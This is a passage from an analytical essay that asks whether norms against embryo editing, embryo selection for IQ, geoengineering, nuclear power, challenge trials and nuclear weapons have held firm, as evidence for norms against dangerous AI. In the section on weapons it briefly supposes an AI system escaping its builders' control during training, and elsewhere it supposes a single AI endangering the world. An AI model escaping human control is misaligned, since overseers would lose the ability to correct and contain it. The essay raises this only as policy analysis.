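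These organisations also had a commercial interest in the norm. The Alliance has more than 400 members, including companies that develop gene therapies for living patients, whose children do not inherit the changes. If a start-up's edited baby fell ill, the scandal could hurt all of these companies, and the statement warns of damage to the credibility of genomic medicine. Embryo editing could also leave them with fewer future patients. Commercial rivalry may therefore help to enforce this norm.

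### What the technology could do

Editing one faulty gene in an embryo is possible, but not yet safe. The edit may reach only some of the embryo's cells, a problem called mosaicism, or change DNA elsewhere in the genome (Smith and Hunt, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, 2026). Base editing, a newer method that changes a single letter of DNA, is more precise. But when researchers at Columbia University tried it in human embryos in 2026, it fixed some mutations and created others, according to a *Chemical & Engineering News* report that the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy shared in June.

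Embryo editing has medical value for only a small share of couples who carry a genetic disease, because most can use IVF and implant an embryo that has not inherited it. For some, this fails. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (September 2026) describes Nicole and Asaf Ezra, whose family carries a mutation that causes growths in the gut and often cancer. After several rounds of IVF they had one healthy embryo, and that pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. Editing could help such couples a great deal, but they are not a large market.

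Enhancement by editing is much further off. Intelligence depends on very many genetic variants, most with tiny effects, and researchers often can't tell which variant in a stretch of DNA causes the effect. Editing would require many changes to a single embryo, each with a chance of error. Kuntz (2022), in *Genomes*, judged that producing an adult with a chosen set of physical or intellectual traits would probably take "many generations", if it was possible at all. Her judgement carries some weight because she was arguing for a stronger American biotechnology programme and had no reason to play down its potential.

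Embryo selection for intelligence, by contrast, already works a little. A laboratory calculates a polygenic score for each embryo by adding up the estimated effects of its genetic variants on IQ. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) simulated embryos from real people's genomes to estimate the gain from implanting the embryo with the highest score.

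Their score explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ among unrelated people. One couple's embryos show only half of that variation because they share the same parents. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the embryos' scores have a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.043/2), or about 2.2 points. The best of five random draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, therefore gives an expected gain of about 2.5 IQ points.

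For any number of embryos, Karavani and colleagues give the approximation

gain ≈ 0.77 × σ × *r* × √(ln *n*),

where σ is the trait's standard deviation, *r* is the correlation between score and trait, and *n* is the number of embryos. Better scores help far more than extra embryos. A score that explains four times as much variation doubles *r* and so doubles the gain, whereas having 1,000 embryos instead of 10 raises it only 1.7 times.

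Later scores predict better. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* presents one from Herasight, a company that sells embryo tests, that explains 16.4% of the variation in a test of reasoning. By the same arithmetic, a couple would gain about 5 points by choosing among five embryos and 6 or 7 by choosing among ten. The gain would be somewhat smaller if the score predicts less well between siblings, as such scores usually do. Critics suspect that scores of this kind partly measure family background, and *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tries to answer them by comparing siblings.

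Sources disagree on how much further the gain can rise. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, from the genetics newsletter The Infinitesimal, uses 14% as the upper limit on the variation between siblings that a score of this type could explain. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent researcher Gwern, used a figure of 33%, based on methods from 2016 and 2017.

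| Estimate | IQ variation explained | Embryos | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 5 | 2.5 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 10 | 3 |
| The Infinitesimal, upper limit | 14% | 10 | 6 |
| Gwern, upper limit | 33% | 10 | 9 |

These are averages, and chance easily outweighs them. Karavani and colleagues calculated that even with a score explaining 15% of the variation and ten embryos to choose from, about a quarter of the selected children would have an IQ below the population average. The Infinitesimal adds that when the same person takes an IQ test twice, a month apart, the two results differ by 8 points on average. Carmi Lab notes that some variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to anorexia and autism, so parents may select for traits they did not intend.

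### Whether any state was tempted

In *The designer baby debate could start a war*, an excerpt from his book *Hacking Darwin*, the writer Jamie Metzl applies the competition claim to genetic enhancement. He imagines a country that opts out of a "genetic arms race" by banning embryo selection and editing. Parents go abroad for these procedures. To enforce the ban, the government would have to test travellers and pregnant women, and even then it could rarely identify an enhanced person without a record of that person's original genome. Meanwhile, children elsewhere do better on IQ tests, talented people emigrate, and the army worries about facing enhanced soldiers. The government eventually gives in or tries to stop other countries, perhaps by force.

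The scenario's most important assumption is that enhancement works well enough for a rival to notice. Metzl supports this by observing that competition has driven evolution for almost 4 billion years. But evolution had thousands of generations for small advantages to add up, far more time than a government has when deciding whether to copy a neighbour.

Writers on security give more specific reasons for concern. Kuntz points out that China punished the scientists behind the 2018 experiment but still permits research on heritable editing that American rules keep out of the main US research centres. She adds that the Chinese government can pool the genetic data of 1.4 billion people, and that a country with thousands of years of history may find a project lasting generations more plausible. The last point is weak, since Chinese officials also face short-term pressures such as annual budgets.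 The one-child policy is a better reason to take the possibility seriously, because it showed that the Chinese government was willing to control reproduction on a vast scale.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats genetic engineering and AI as parts of one contest between the United States and China. Its *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom in ethical standards and considers cooperation on genetics unlikely. It predicts that either government would start an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme if it believed reaching some milestone first would bring a large strategic advantage. This may be true, but the prediction doesn't establish whether genetic enhancement offers such a milestone.

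The most specific claim about a state programme is second-hand. *The Ethics and Security Challenge of Gene Editing* (Biberman, 2023) quotes a biographer of the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna as writing that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a project with her laboratory to study how to create genetically enhanced soldiers. If the biographer is right, the American military has taken some interest in enhancement. But such a study is very different from editing embryos, and an army that wants better soldiers this decade would try to alter adults rather than embryos. A government could also hide a programme, so a lack of public evidence does not prove that none exists.

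A stronger reason to doubt that states were seriously tempted is that embryo selection would benefit a country slowly and, at current rates of IVF, very little. A child selected as an embryo in 2026 would not start work until the mid-2040s. About 96,000 American babies, or 2.6% of births, came from IVF in 2023, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. If all their parents had chosen the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, and each baby had gained 5 points as a result, the average IQ of all American babies born that year would have risen by 0.13 points. To raise the average by the full 5 points, the government would have had to persuade the parents of the other 3.6 million babies to use IVF too, which is expensive and uncomfortable and carries some health risks for the mother. It would have had to do the same every year for about forty years before most workers had been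 selected as embryos.

A government that discounts the future at 5% a year values a benefit of $100 in twenty years at $38 today, and a politician who faces an election in four years may value it at much less. A state could expect to gain little from enhancement, and only after many years, while the costs were high and a rival's head start posed little threat. Restraint was therefore in states' interests even without a norm, so we can learn almost nothing from their behaviour about whether a norm can overcome security competition.

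Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected embryo selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years. They thought the effects could be very large if scientists learned to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then produce many more embryos and breed several generations of them in a dish before implanting one. A government might find this technology much more tempting, although it would still have to wait for the children to grow up.

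### Start-ups and the market for embryos

The delay that makes enhancement unattractive to a government does little to discourage a company, because parents pay before the child is born.

Lucas Harrington, who earned his doctorate in Doudna's laboratory, announced the embryo-editing company Preventive in 2025. He said it had raised almost $30 million, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2025). Katherine Long, who investigated the company for the *Wall Street Journal*, told KQED that it aimed to create a genetically engineered baby by editing embryos. The *Journal* reported that Preventive had considered testing in the United Arab Emirates, where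 the rules on embryo editing are looser, according to The Independent.

Another company, Manhattan Genomics, shut down in March 2026. Its co-founder Cathy Tie blamed "co-founder conflict", Undark reports, so the closure is not evidence that stigma drove it out of business. She then started Origin Genomics, which takes stem cells from donated embryos and tests which editing tools correct a disease mutation. She told NPR that this was "the very first step", and she hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift its ban. The Ezras have invested in the company and given it three of their affected embryos.

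The norm still influences how these companies behave. Harrington set up Preventive as a public benefit corporation, which commits it to a social purpose as well as profit, and both he and Tie describe their aim as preventing disease. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that he doesn't believe such companies and thinks their real business is improving babies. Even if he is right, they evidently think that openly offering enhancement would hurt them. Tie also assured NPR that He Jiankui, with whom she was personally involved after his release from prison, has no part in Origin, which suggests that being associated with him carries a stigma.

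Some enthusiasts are less cautious. In June 2025 about 100 people met in Berkeley to discuss the future of reproduction, and some hoped to engineer smarter and stronger children. Undark reports that the organisers wanted to introduce investors to companies and scientists to entrepreneurs. They barred participants from revealing who else was there. Conferences on many subjects have this rule, but it is especially useful to people who want to explore an idea without being linked to it.

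It is unclear whether commercial competition is eroding the norm. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who edited embryos at Oregon Health & Science University, told Undark that in six years he had seen no sign that anyone wanted to take the work to the clinic, until several companies emerged in 2025. Competitors may have spurred one another on, but better editing tools and wealthy investors could have produced the same cluster without any rivalry. The companies clearly have a profit motive, but there is little sign that any of them has cut its safety tests because a rival might get there first. Such pressure seems more likely once a clinic abroad starts accepting patients. The lawyer R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears such "genome-editing tourism".

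The established gene-therapy organisations responded in November 2025 by repeating their call for a ten-year moratorium and criticising commercial efforts to make heritable editing seem normal (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

Embryo selection has a more developed market. In 2019, the company Genomic Prediction was already scoring embryos for disease risk, and by 2026 other companies were screening them for IQ and height. Competition gives these companies a reason to improve the technology, since more accurate scores are easier to sell, but less reason to be honest about its limits. There is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before a company may use it to choose embryos, and companies that advertise misleadingly face few consequences (Live Science, 2026).

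### Law, stigma and technical limits

The five questions give different answers for each technology.

| | Editing to prevent disease | Editing for enhancement | Selecting embryos for IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it feasible? | Partly, with serious errors | No | Yes, by about 2019 |
| Was it valuable? | Yes, to a small number of couples | Potentially very | A few IQ points |
| Could the actor capture the value? | A company could charge parents | A company could, but a state would wait decades | A company could charge parents |
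| Was a rival close? | Not before about 2025 | No known rival | Yes, other companies |
| Would restraint have happened without the norm? | Perhaps not | Yes, so far | Companies in the US did not hold back |

Selection for IQ is the clearest case of stigma failing to keep a product off the market. It recalls eugenics more directly than correcting a disease gene does, yet it is legal in the United States, and companies began selling it within a few years of it becoming possible. Disapproval may still have reduced demand or kept some clinics from offering it. The general public may also disapprove less strongly than experts do. Immordino and colleagues found that only about 6% of Americans wanted to prohibit the enhancement technology described to them.

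Unlike selection, editing is both illegal and unsafe, so comparing the two cannot show whether the law or the errors did more to hold companies back. Technical limits were enough to prevent enhancement by editing. Even with no critics, no regulator and unlimited money, a company could not have edited an embryo to be much more intelligent, because nobody knew which changes to make.

The norm is more likely to have delayed editing to prevent disease. He Jiankui's experiment showed that by 2018 a scientist could produce an edited baby, although the editing was done badly. Without the outcry and the laws, others would probably have tried within a few years, starting with couples who had no healthy embryos. The norm may also be partly responsible for the technical limits. CRISPR went from its invention as an editing tool in 2012 to an approved treatment for living patients in 2023, with ample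 funding and many clinical trials. Embryo editing had little of either. The technique would probably be safer today if scientists had felt free to develop it, though more research would not have removed every error.

The norm's best-supported success is therefore delaying, by some years, a treatment with a small market and, until recently, no serious commercial rivals. This is real restraint, but it is much easier to achieve than the restraint that advocates of a norm against dangerous AI want.

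### How far the comparison with AI holds

In both genetic enhancement and AI, scientists who know one another across borders do much of the work, and one group's mistake can damage the others' reputation. Writers on security also cite China in both fields as a reason not to fall behind. The genetic arms race they predicted has not visibly happened, which is a reason to be careful with such predictions in general. But it is weak evidence about AI, because the most likely explanation is that enhancement offered states only small benefits after a long delay.

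AI brings benefits much sooner than embryo selection. A company can sell access to a new model within months of training it, and a government can use the same model for intelligence or cyberattacks in the same year. A rival's lead in AI could therefore matter within one leader's term of office, while a lead in embryo selection would barely show before the 2040s.

AI developers also capture more of the value they create. An IVF clinic or testing company earns a fee for each family, while most of the benefit goes to the child and the child's future employers, who may be in another country. An AI company can sell one model to millions of customers and use it to speed up its own research. AI attracts far more investment as a result. CNAS cites Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure that companies announced at the White House in January 2025. Preventive's $30 million is less than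 a ten-thousandth of that. Disapproval strong enough to deter an embryo-editing company might therefore have little effect on an AI company.

AI should be easier to restrain than embryo editing while the work is under way, because it is harder to hide. He Jiankui surprised the world because editing an embryo takes only a small laboratory and a fertility clinic, and nobody can recognise an edited child by sight. Training one of the most capable AI models takes a large datacentre that uses as much electricity as a town. Outsiders can see the building, though not what the company is training inside it. Once the work is done, AI may be harder to restrain, because a company can profit from a secret model by using it internally. A scientist who edits an embryo in secret gets no credit for it, so an ambitious one has a reason to reveal the work, as He Jiankui did.

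More people are in a position to refuse their help in genetics than in AI. A scientist who wants to make an edited baby needs fertility doctors, a clinic, suppliers, a woman willing to carry the pregnancy and, in most countries, a regulator's permission. The doctors can lose their licences, and the 2025 call for a moratorium asked suppliers and funders to refuse as well. An AI company needs advanced chips, electricity and skilled engineers. Few firms can make the chips, so a government could slow AI development by restricting their supply, as the United States has tried to do to China with export controls. But chipmakers and power companies earn more when AI companies expand, and AI engineers have no licence to lose, so they have less reason to refuse than doctors do.

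## Civil technologies that were held back

AI Impacts looked for cases in which people had given up much more than states did by leaving embryo selection alone. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He estimated the value of each technology and identified who had reason to want it and who had obstructed it. Korzekwa then drew lessons for AI in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023). Many of the estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, so the studies are better evidence of how restraint came about than of how much people gave up.

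### Geoengineering

Most geoengineering proposals involve spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight, as sulphur from large volcanic eruptions does. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (Heninger, AI Impacts, 2023) estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, roughly a thousand times as much. Side effects, such as reduced solar power and perhaps poorer harvests, might cost another $100 billion a year.

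No country has tried solar geoengineering. Heninger argues that this is because opponents acted at three successive levels (scientific papers, outdoor experiments and deployment), and blocking an early level also blocks the later ones. Before 2006, climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an essay about it. By 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

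Such a fast rise suggests that many researchers were already interested but had kept quiet because they expected their colleagues to disapprove. Worry about climate change was also growing in those years, so the number of papers would probably have risen without Crutzen, though more slowly. Korzekwa takes the episode as evidence that a few prestigious scientists can decide what a small field considers acceptable. A norm that depends on a few respected people can therefore end when one of them changes their mind.

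The norm against outdoor experiments lasted longer. Heninger found two attempts since 2010 to test particles in the stratosphere, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed such tests, and funding agencies seemed to follow their advice. Local opposition mattered too. The Saami people of Scandinavia opposed a test planned in Sweden for 2021, and residents of Alameda, California, quickly stopped a 2024 experiment that sprayed sea salt from an old aircraft carrier, according to Marcus, in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*. These experiments were far too small to affect the climate, but people worry about what they "will lead to next and next and next", the climate scientist Katharine Ricke told Undark in *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024).

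Heninger considers the risks of geoengineering much smaller than those of letting climate change continue, but Tang and Kemp (2024) warn in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* that its unforeseen consequences could be dramatic. One known danger is termination shock. If countries sprayed particles for decades and then stopped because of a war or financial collapse, the masked warming would return very quickly. A government that takes these dangers seriously may be holding back in its own interest, whatever other governments think of geoengineering.

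### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a better test of political choice, because technical limits cannot explain why countries with access to the same technology treated it so differently. Heninger's second study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), contrasts France with Italy. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government committed to nuclear power without a public or parliamentary debate, and by 2023 nuclear power supplied 70% of France's electricity. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, 94% of voters rejected the plan.

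Nuclear plants became too expensive to build in the United States, though the country never banned them. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Korzekwa attributes the increase in cost to safety regulation. Heninger thinks the most damaging rules were those that changed while a plant was under construction, because builders then had to redo finished work.

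Heninger estimates what the country gave up by supposing that better regulation would have made nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. The United States uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so switching a fifth of that from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, it would save close to no money and only about 2,000 lives a year. American utilities moved heavily from coal to gas between 2010 and 2022, so by 2022 most had little financial reason to want a reactor, even with lighter regulation.

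Regulation may not explain the whole ninefold increase. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, argues that government subsidies in the 1960s encouraged companies to try many different designs and build ever larger plants, which contributed to the cost and construction failures of the next decade. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, argues that the increase resulted from policy choices, because some other countries avoided it. South Korea, for example, builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. This shows that high costs were avoidable, but it doesn't separate the effect of safety rules from that of poor management. Some rules also had causes other than stigma, since a regulator may require thicker concrete simply because its engineers think it necessary.

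Public fear had a clearer effect in Germany. Angela Merkel's government had reversed an earlier plan to phase out nuclear power, but after Fukushima and the mass protests that followed, it decided to close every plant. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear capacity cost $3.4 billion a year in extra operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year. The same estimate put the value of the lower accident risk and avoided waste at $0.2 billion. Given the timing, the accident almost certainly mattered. But Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a Green Party that had served in government, and without them the same accident might have changed little. Korzekwa is unsure how much famous accidents create opposition and how much they just give existing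 opponents a good example.

When a country stops building reactors, it also stops learning how to build them cheaply. The cost of many technologies falls by a roughly constant fraction each time total production doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, five doublings cut it by two thirds. Korzekwa reports that nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce the number of new plants and of small experiments with new designs. With fewer plants, builders had less chance to learn how to lower costs, and high costs then discouraged even companies that had no objection to nuclear power. A norm can therefore still have an effect long after most people have stopped believing in it.

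### Human challenge trials

In a standard vaccine trial, tens of thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers wait to see who catches the disease. A challenge trial needs only a few hundred volunteers because researchers deliberately expose them all to the virus. Scientists and ethicists proposed such trials for covid in March 2020. Korzekwa thinks they might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month, and AI Impacts estimates the loss from not using them at $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that estimated a time saving of one to eight months.

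Korzekwa attributes the rarity of challenge trials to ethical concerns, which review boards enforce when they decide whether to approve medical research. Opponents often cite the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Review boards also have an incentive to refuse, because people blame a board if it approves a trial and a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone blames it if it rejects the trial and thousands die waiting for a vaccine. By the time British researchers submitted their plan, they estimated the risk of death for a young, healthy volunteer at 1 in 250,000. With 300 volunteers, the chance of any deaths would have been about 1 in 800, though nobody knew how many volunteers might suffer lasting illness.

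Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, gives a different account of why companies did without challenge trials, in which the trials would not have sped up the first vaccines. Before infecting anyone, researchers had to manufacture a suitable strain of the virus, find secure facilities and work out a safe dose, which experts thought could take from a few months to more than a year. Meanwhile, the American government spent over $18 billion on testing and manufacturing vaccines. Pfizer and Moderna began their large standard trials in July 2020 and reported success in November, helped by the rapid spread of the virus. The first British challenge volunteers were not infected until March 2021.

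Rosenheck is probably right about what companies could have done in 2020 with nothing prepared. But they may have been unprepared because of earlier disapproval, since a profession that ran challenge trials routinely would have had facilities and procedures ready. Still, the norm against these trials was weaker than a taboo. American government scientists, a British consortium, and Johnson & Johnson with a Dutch university all prepared covid challenge trials, although only the British ran one during the pandemic. By one count in PharmaVoice, researchers start about 30 challenge trials a year for all diseases. This is only 2% of infectious-disease trials, but the number is rising.

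### Who would have gained

Korzekwa's main doubt, about whether any single actor could have captured the value, applies most strongly to geoengineering.

| Technology | Estimated benefit to society | Likely gain to an actor able to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| US nuclear power in place of coal | $16 billion a year in cheaper electricity, $30 billion in avoided climate damage and 20,000 lives | Some share of the $16 billion |
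| Covid challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Faster trials, but perhaps few extra vaccine sales |

Heninger considered other actors who might pay for geoengineering and found none with a strong reason to do so. A coastal city can build levees for the same price or less. The largest oil companies earn $10–25 billion a year, so cooling the planet to protect their market could take much of their profit, and customers might boycott them for it. Vaccine makers had little financial reason to move faster, since they could sell about as many doses two months later. But governments spend large sums on public health, so the benefits to society gave at least some officials a reason to act.

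Competitive pressure was also weak in these cases. If China cooled the planet, the United States would get cooler without paying anything, so it has little reason to rush to do so first. A country that avoids nuclear power may pay more for electricity than its neighbour, but it's unlikely to lose a war as a result. The three cases are good evidence that people will give up large social benefits because of a norm or a fear of accidents, but much weaker evidence that a company or state will hold back when a rival stands to gain at its expense.

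Korzekwa also doubts that an equally successful norm would be enough for AI. Two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so a norm that stops most of them prevents most of the harm. But if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, a norm that stopped nine companies out of ten would still fail. The taboo on geoengineering research began when few scientists worked on the subject, whereas many people have already built careers in AI.

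### Lists of abandoned technologies

Three cases could be exceptions, so Maas's catalogue of about 160 candidates seems to offer stronger evidence. Besides weapons, the examples in his Verfassungsblog essay include nuclear-powered aircraft, a French train that floated on air, an early Soviet computer network and an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The reasons they were held back vary widely. Maas says the French train ended because of conflicts of interest among officials, and the nuclear aircraft because of risk and cost. He found only a few cases in which moral concern, treaty commitments, public pressure or international standing seemed decisive.

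Critics object that many of these technologies cost too much or worked badly. For example, a nuclear-powered aircraft had to carry heavy shielding to protect its crew from the reactor, and long-range missiles could do much of its military work. Maas replies that people accept this explanation too readily in hindsight. Once a project has been cancelled, they assume that it was never viable and that its sponsors would have raced to build it if it had been. The best way to settle a particular case is to find out what the people who cancelled the project believed at the time.

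Such lists leave out the failures, so even a longer one would not show how often norms succeed. A list might contain 40 technologies that people condemned and then never built. Those 40 would be 80% of all condemned technologies if there were 50 in total, but only 2% if there were 2,000, and the list would look the same in both cases. Josty (2026), in *Resistance is futile, or is it?*, describes a famous failure. In the early 1800s, English textile workers known as Luddites fought the introduction of automated weaving machinery, which spread anyway.

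Maas suspects that his survey undercounts restraint, because some rejected ideas may leave no public record. If a company's directors reject an idea in a single meeting because it seems shameful, later historians may not know that anyone considered it. These omissions may not cancel out the errors in the other direction, and nobody knows which are larger.

A better study would start with technologies that people condemned at a certain date, perhaps in 1970 newspapers, and follow all of them to the present. It would also follow similar technologies that nobody condemned. Most new ideas fail, so if 80% of the uncondemned technologies also went unbuilt, the 80% rate among condemned ones would be no evidence that disapproval had any effect.

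### Pauses that biologists chose

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying dangerous genes might escape from a laboratory. Scientists appear to have respected the request. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, based its 1976 guidelines on these rules.

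The pause lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments, so scientists gave up little by observing it. The guidelines faced a harder test soon afterwards, when several teams raced to make bacteria produce human insulin. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used genetic material that the government had not yet certified. It said it had destroyed the results and started again with approved material. A Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory in 1978 because it needed stricter containment than it had at home. Genentech won the race using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines restricted less. Competition led rivals to look for ways around the guidelines, and at least one team broke them, but scientists did not abandon them. The guidelines slowed the work but still allowed teams to pursue bacterial insulin, which made them much easier to accept than a permanent ban.

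Biologists are trying to prevent the creation of mirror-image bacteria. Many biological molecules can take a left- or right-handed form. All known organisms use the same form of each, but a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it. Thirty-eight scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* in December 2024 that such a bacterium could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They urged researchers not to make one and funders not to support attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

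These scientists gave up a project they had wanted to pursue, but the circumstances made it easier to stop. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so no rival was about to make one. Chemists can make mirror-image molecules for use as drugs without creating a living cell, so most of the medical benefit remains available. An escaped mirror bacterium could also kill the people who made it, so anyone who believes the warning has a selfish reason to stop, even if no colleague would disapprove of continuing. The effort is a good model for acting early, but it has not yet been tested against a company that expects to make money from mirror bacteria.

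### Commercial pressure in 2026

Some companies now pursue geoengineering commercially. By September 2026, the American-Israeli start-up Stardust Solutions had raised $75 million to develop reflective particles, and it wants governments as customers (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). A much smaller company, Make Sunsets, releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits" online (Green Prophet, *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun*, 2026).

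Stardust's behaviour suggests that the norm against outdoor experiments still has some force. In March, IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that the company planned to start such experiments as early as April. But in April, Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026), drawing on a report in *The Atlantic*, wrote that Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, had promised no field tests until specific rules existed. Stardust hopes to sell to governments, so it has good reason not to defy them. Make Sunsets was less willing to wait, but Kloosterman's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reported in December that it had only 13 months of cash left. Stigma may have hurt its sales, or few people may have wanted to buy cooling credits anyway.

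Commercial interest has done more to weaken another norm, openness in research. As of April 2026, Stardust had not revealed what its particles were made of, though Yedvab said it would within months. University scientists normally publish such details so that others can check for dangers, but a company with a valuable invention has reason to keep them secret.

The taboo on discussing geoengineering has also weakened further, but commerce does not seem to be the main cause. In October 2026, a non-profit held a three-day summit in Iceland on deliberately intervening in the climate, which more than 250 people attended, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The non-profit's chief scientist, Joshua Elliott, said that existing efforts could no longer lead to a safe climate and described Donald Trump's second election as a "nail in the coffin".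 Fear of climate change seems to be persuading people who have no commercial interest in geoengineering.

Commercial pressure is having a clearer effect on nuclear power, and much of it comes from AI. Datacentres need large amounts of reliable electricity, and MasterResource describes technology companies' plans to build small reactors beside them. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies, by claiming urgent need, have put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators to reconsider established safety standards. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the same institute, say that the government justified such changes by citing an AI arms race. Rivalry over one technology can therefore weaken restraint on a largely unrelated one.

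Restrictions on nuclear power began to loosen before the rush to build AI datacentres. Kentucky lifted its moratorium on new nuclear plants in 2017, according to Shapero's *Evaluating Economic Factors in the Consideration of Applications*. But looser regulation does not quickly produce electricity. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future* reported more than 60 reactors under construction worldwide and none in the United States. The last two large American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost $35 billion against a budget of $14 billion and took seven years longer than planned, as their former project director wrote in the Washington Examiner. The second cost much less than the first because the builders had learned from their mistakes, according to AEI's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*. Builders may need to complete several more plants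 to recover the skills they lost, even though a president can order a regulator to change its rules within months.

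## Weapons as the harder test

Weapons are a harder test of the norms claim than power stations or vaccine trials, because a state that gives up a weapon may lose a war. It faces a real rival that will exploit any advantage. A state that uses an effective weapon also gains directly, by winning battles and losing fewer soldiers. If a government still does not use such a weapon, either the norm against it is strong or the government has some other reason to hold back.

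Most of these norms forbid using a weapon, and states often kept building weapons that they hesitated to use. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) traces a norm against nuclear attack back to the early 1950s, yet the American stockpile grew from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953. A norm against use would help with AI if the danger came from how people use it. If an AI system could escape its builders' control during training, guarding against that would require a norm against building it, which is harder to establish.

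### Explanations for nuclear non-use

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Most people credit deterrence, the expectation that a nuclear-armed opponent would strike back. Deterrence explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other after the late 1950s, but not why nuclear powers held back against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam, Britain fought Argentina over the Falklands with conventional weapons, and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan without winning.

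*Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reviews the other explanations. Commanders may have thought that nuclear weapons would achieve little in the circumstances. Leaders may have feared retaliation from the enemy's nuclear-armed ally, or worried that using the bomb would make it easier for other countries to use it later. A taboo may also have restrained leaders, either because they thought a nuclear attack was wrong or because they expected other people to condemn it. Survey experiments on public attitudes have not settled how strong the taboo is.

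Tannenwald studied American decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons in four wars where the enemy could not have retaliated in kind: against Japan in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam and in the Gulf in 1991. If only material factors mattered, officials should have argued about targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war. If there was a taboo, they should also have discussed it, either because breaking it would do political damage or as a reason in itself not to use the weapons.

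In 1945 she found little such talk. American bombers had already burned down much of urban Japan, and most officials assumed they would drop the atomic bomb as soon as they had one. Afterwards, 80% of Americans surveyed approved. But five years later, when President Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering atomic weapons for Korea, the British prime minister rushed to Washington. A State Department official warned that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", so using it would turn world opinion against the United States even if it did no more damage than ordinary bombs.

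### Eisenhower and Korea, 1953

President Eisenhower took office in January 1953 determined to end the war in Korea. The State Department's historians later published minutes of his National Security Council, a committee of senior officials he chaired, and the minutes show how his thinking developed.

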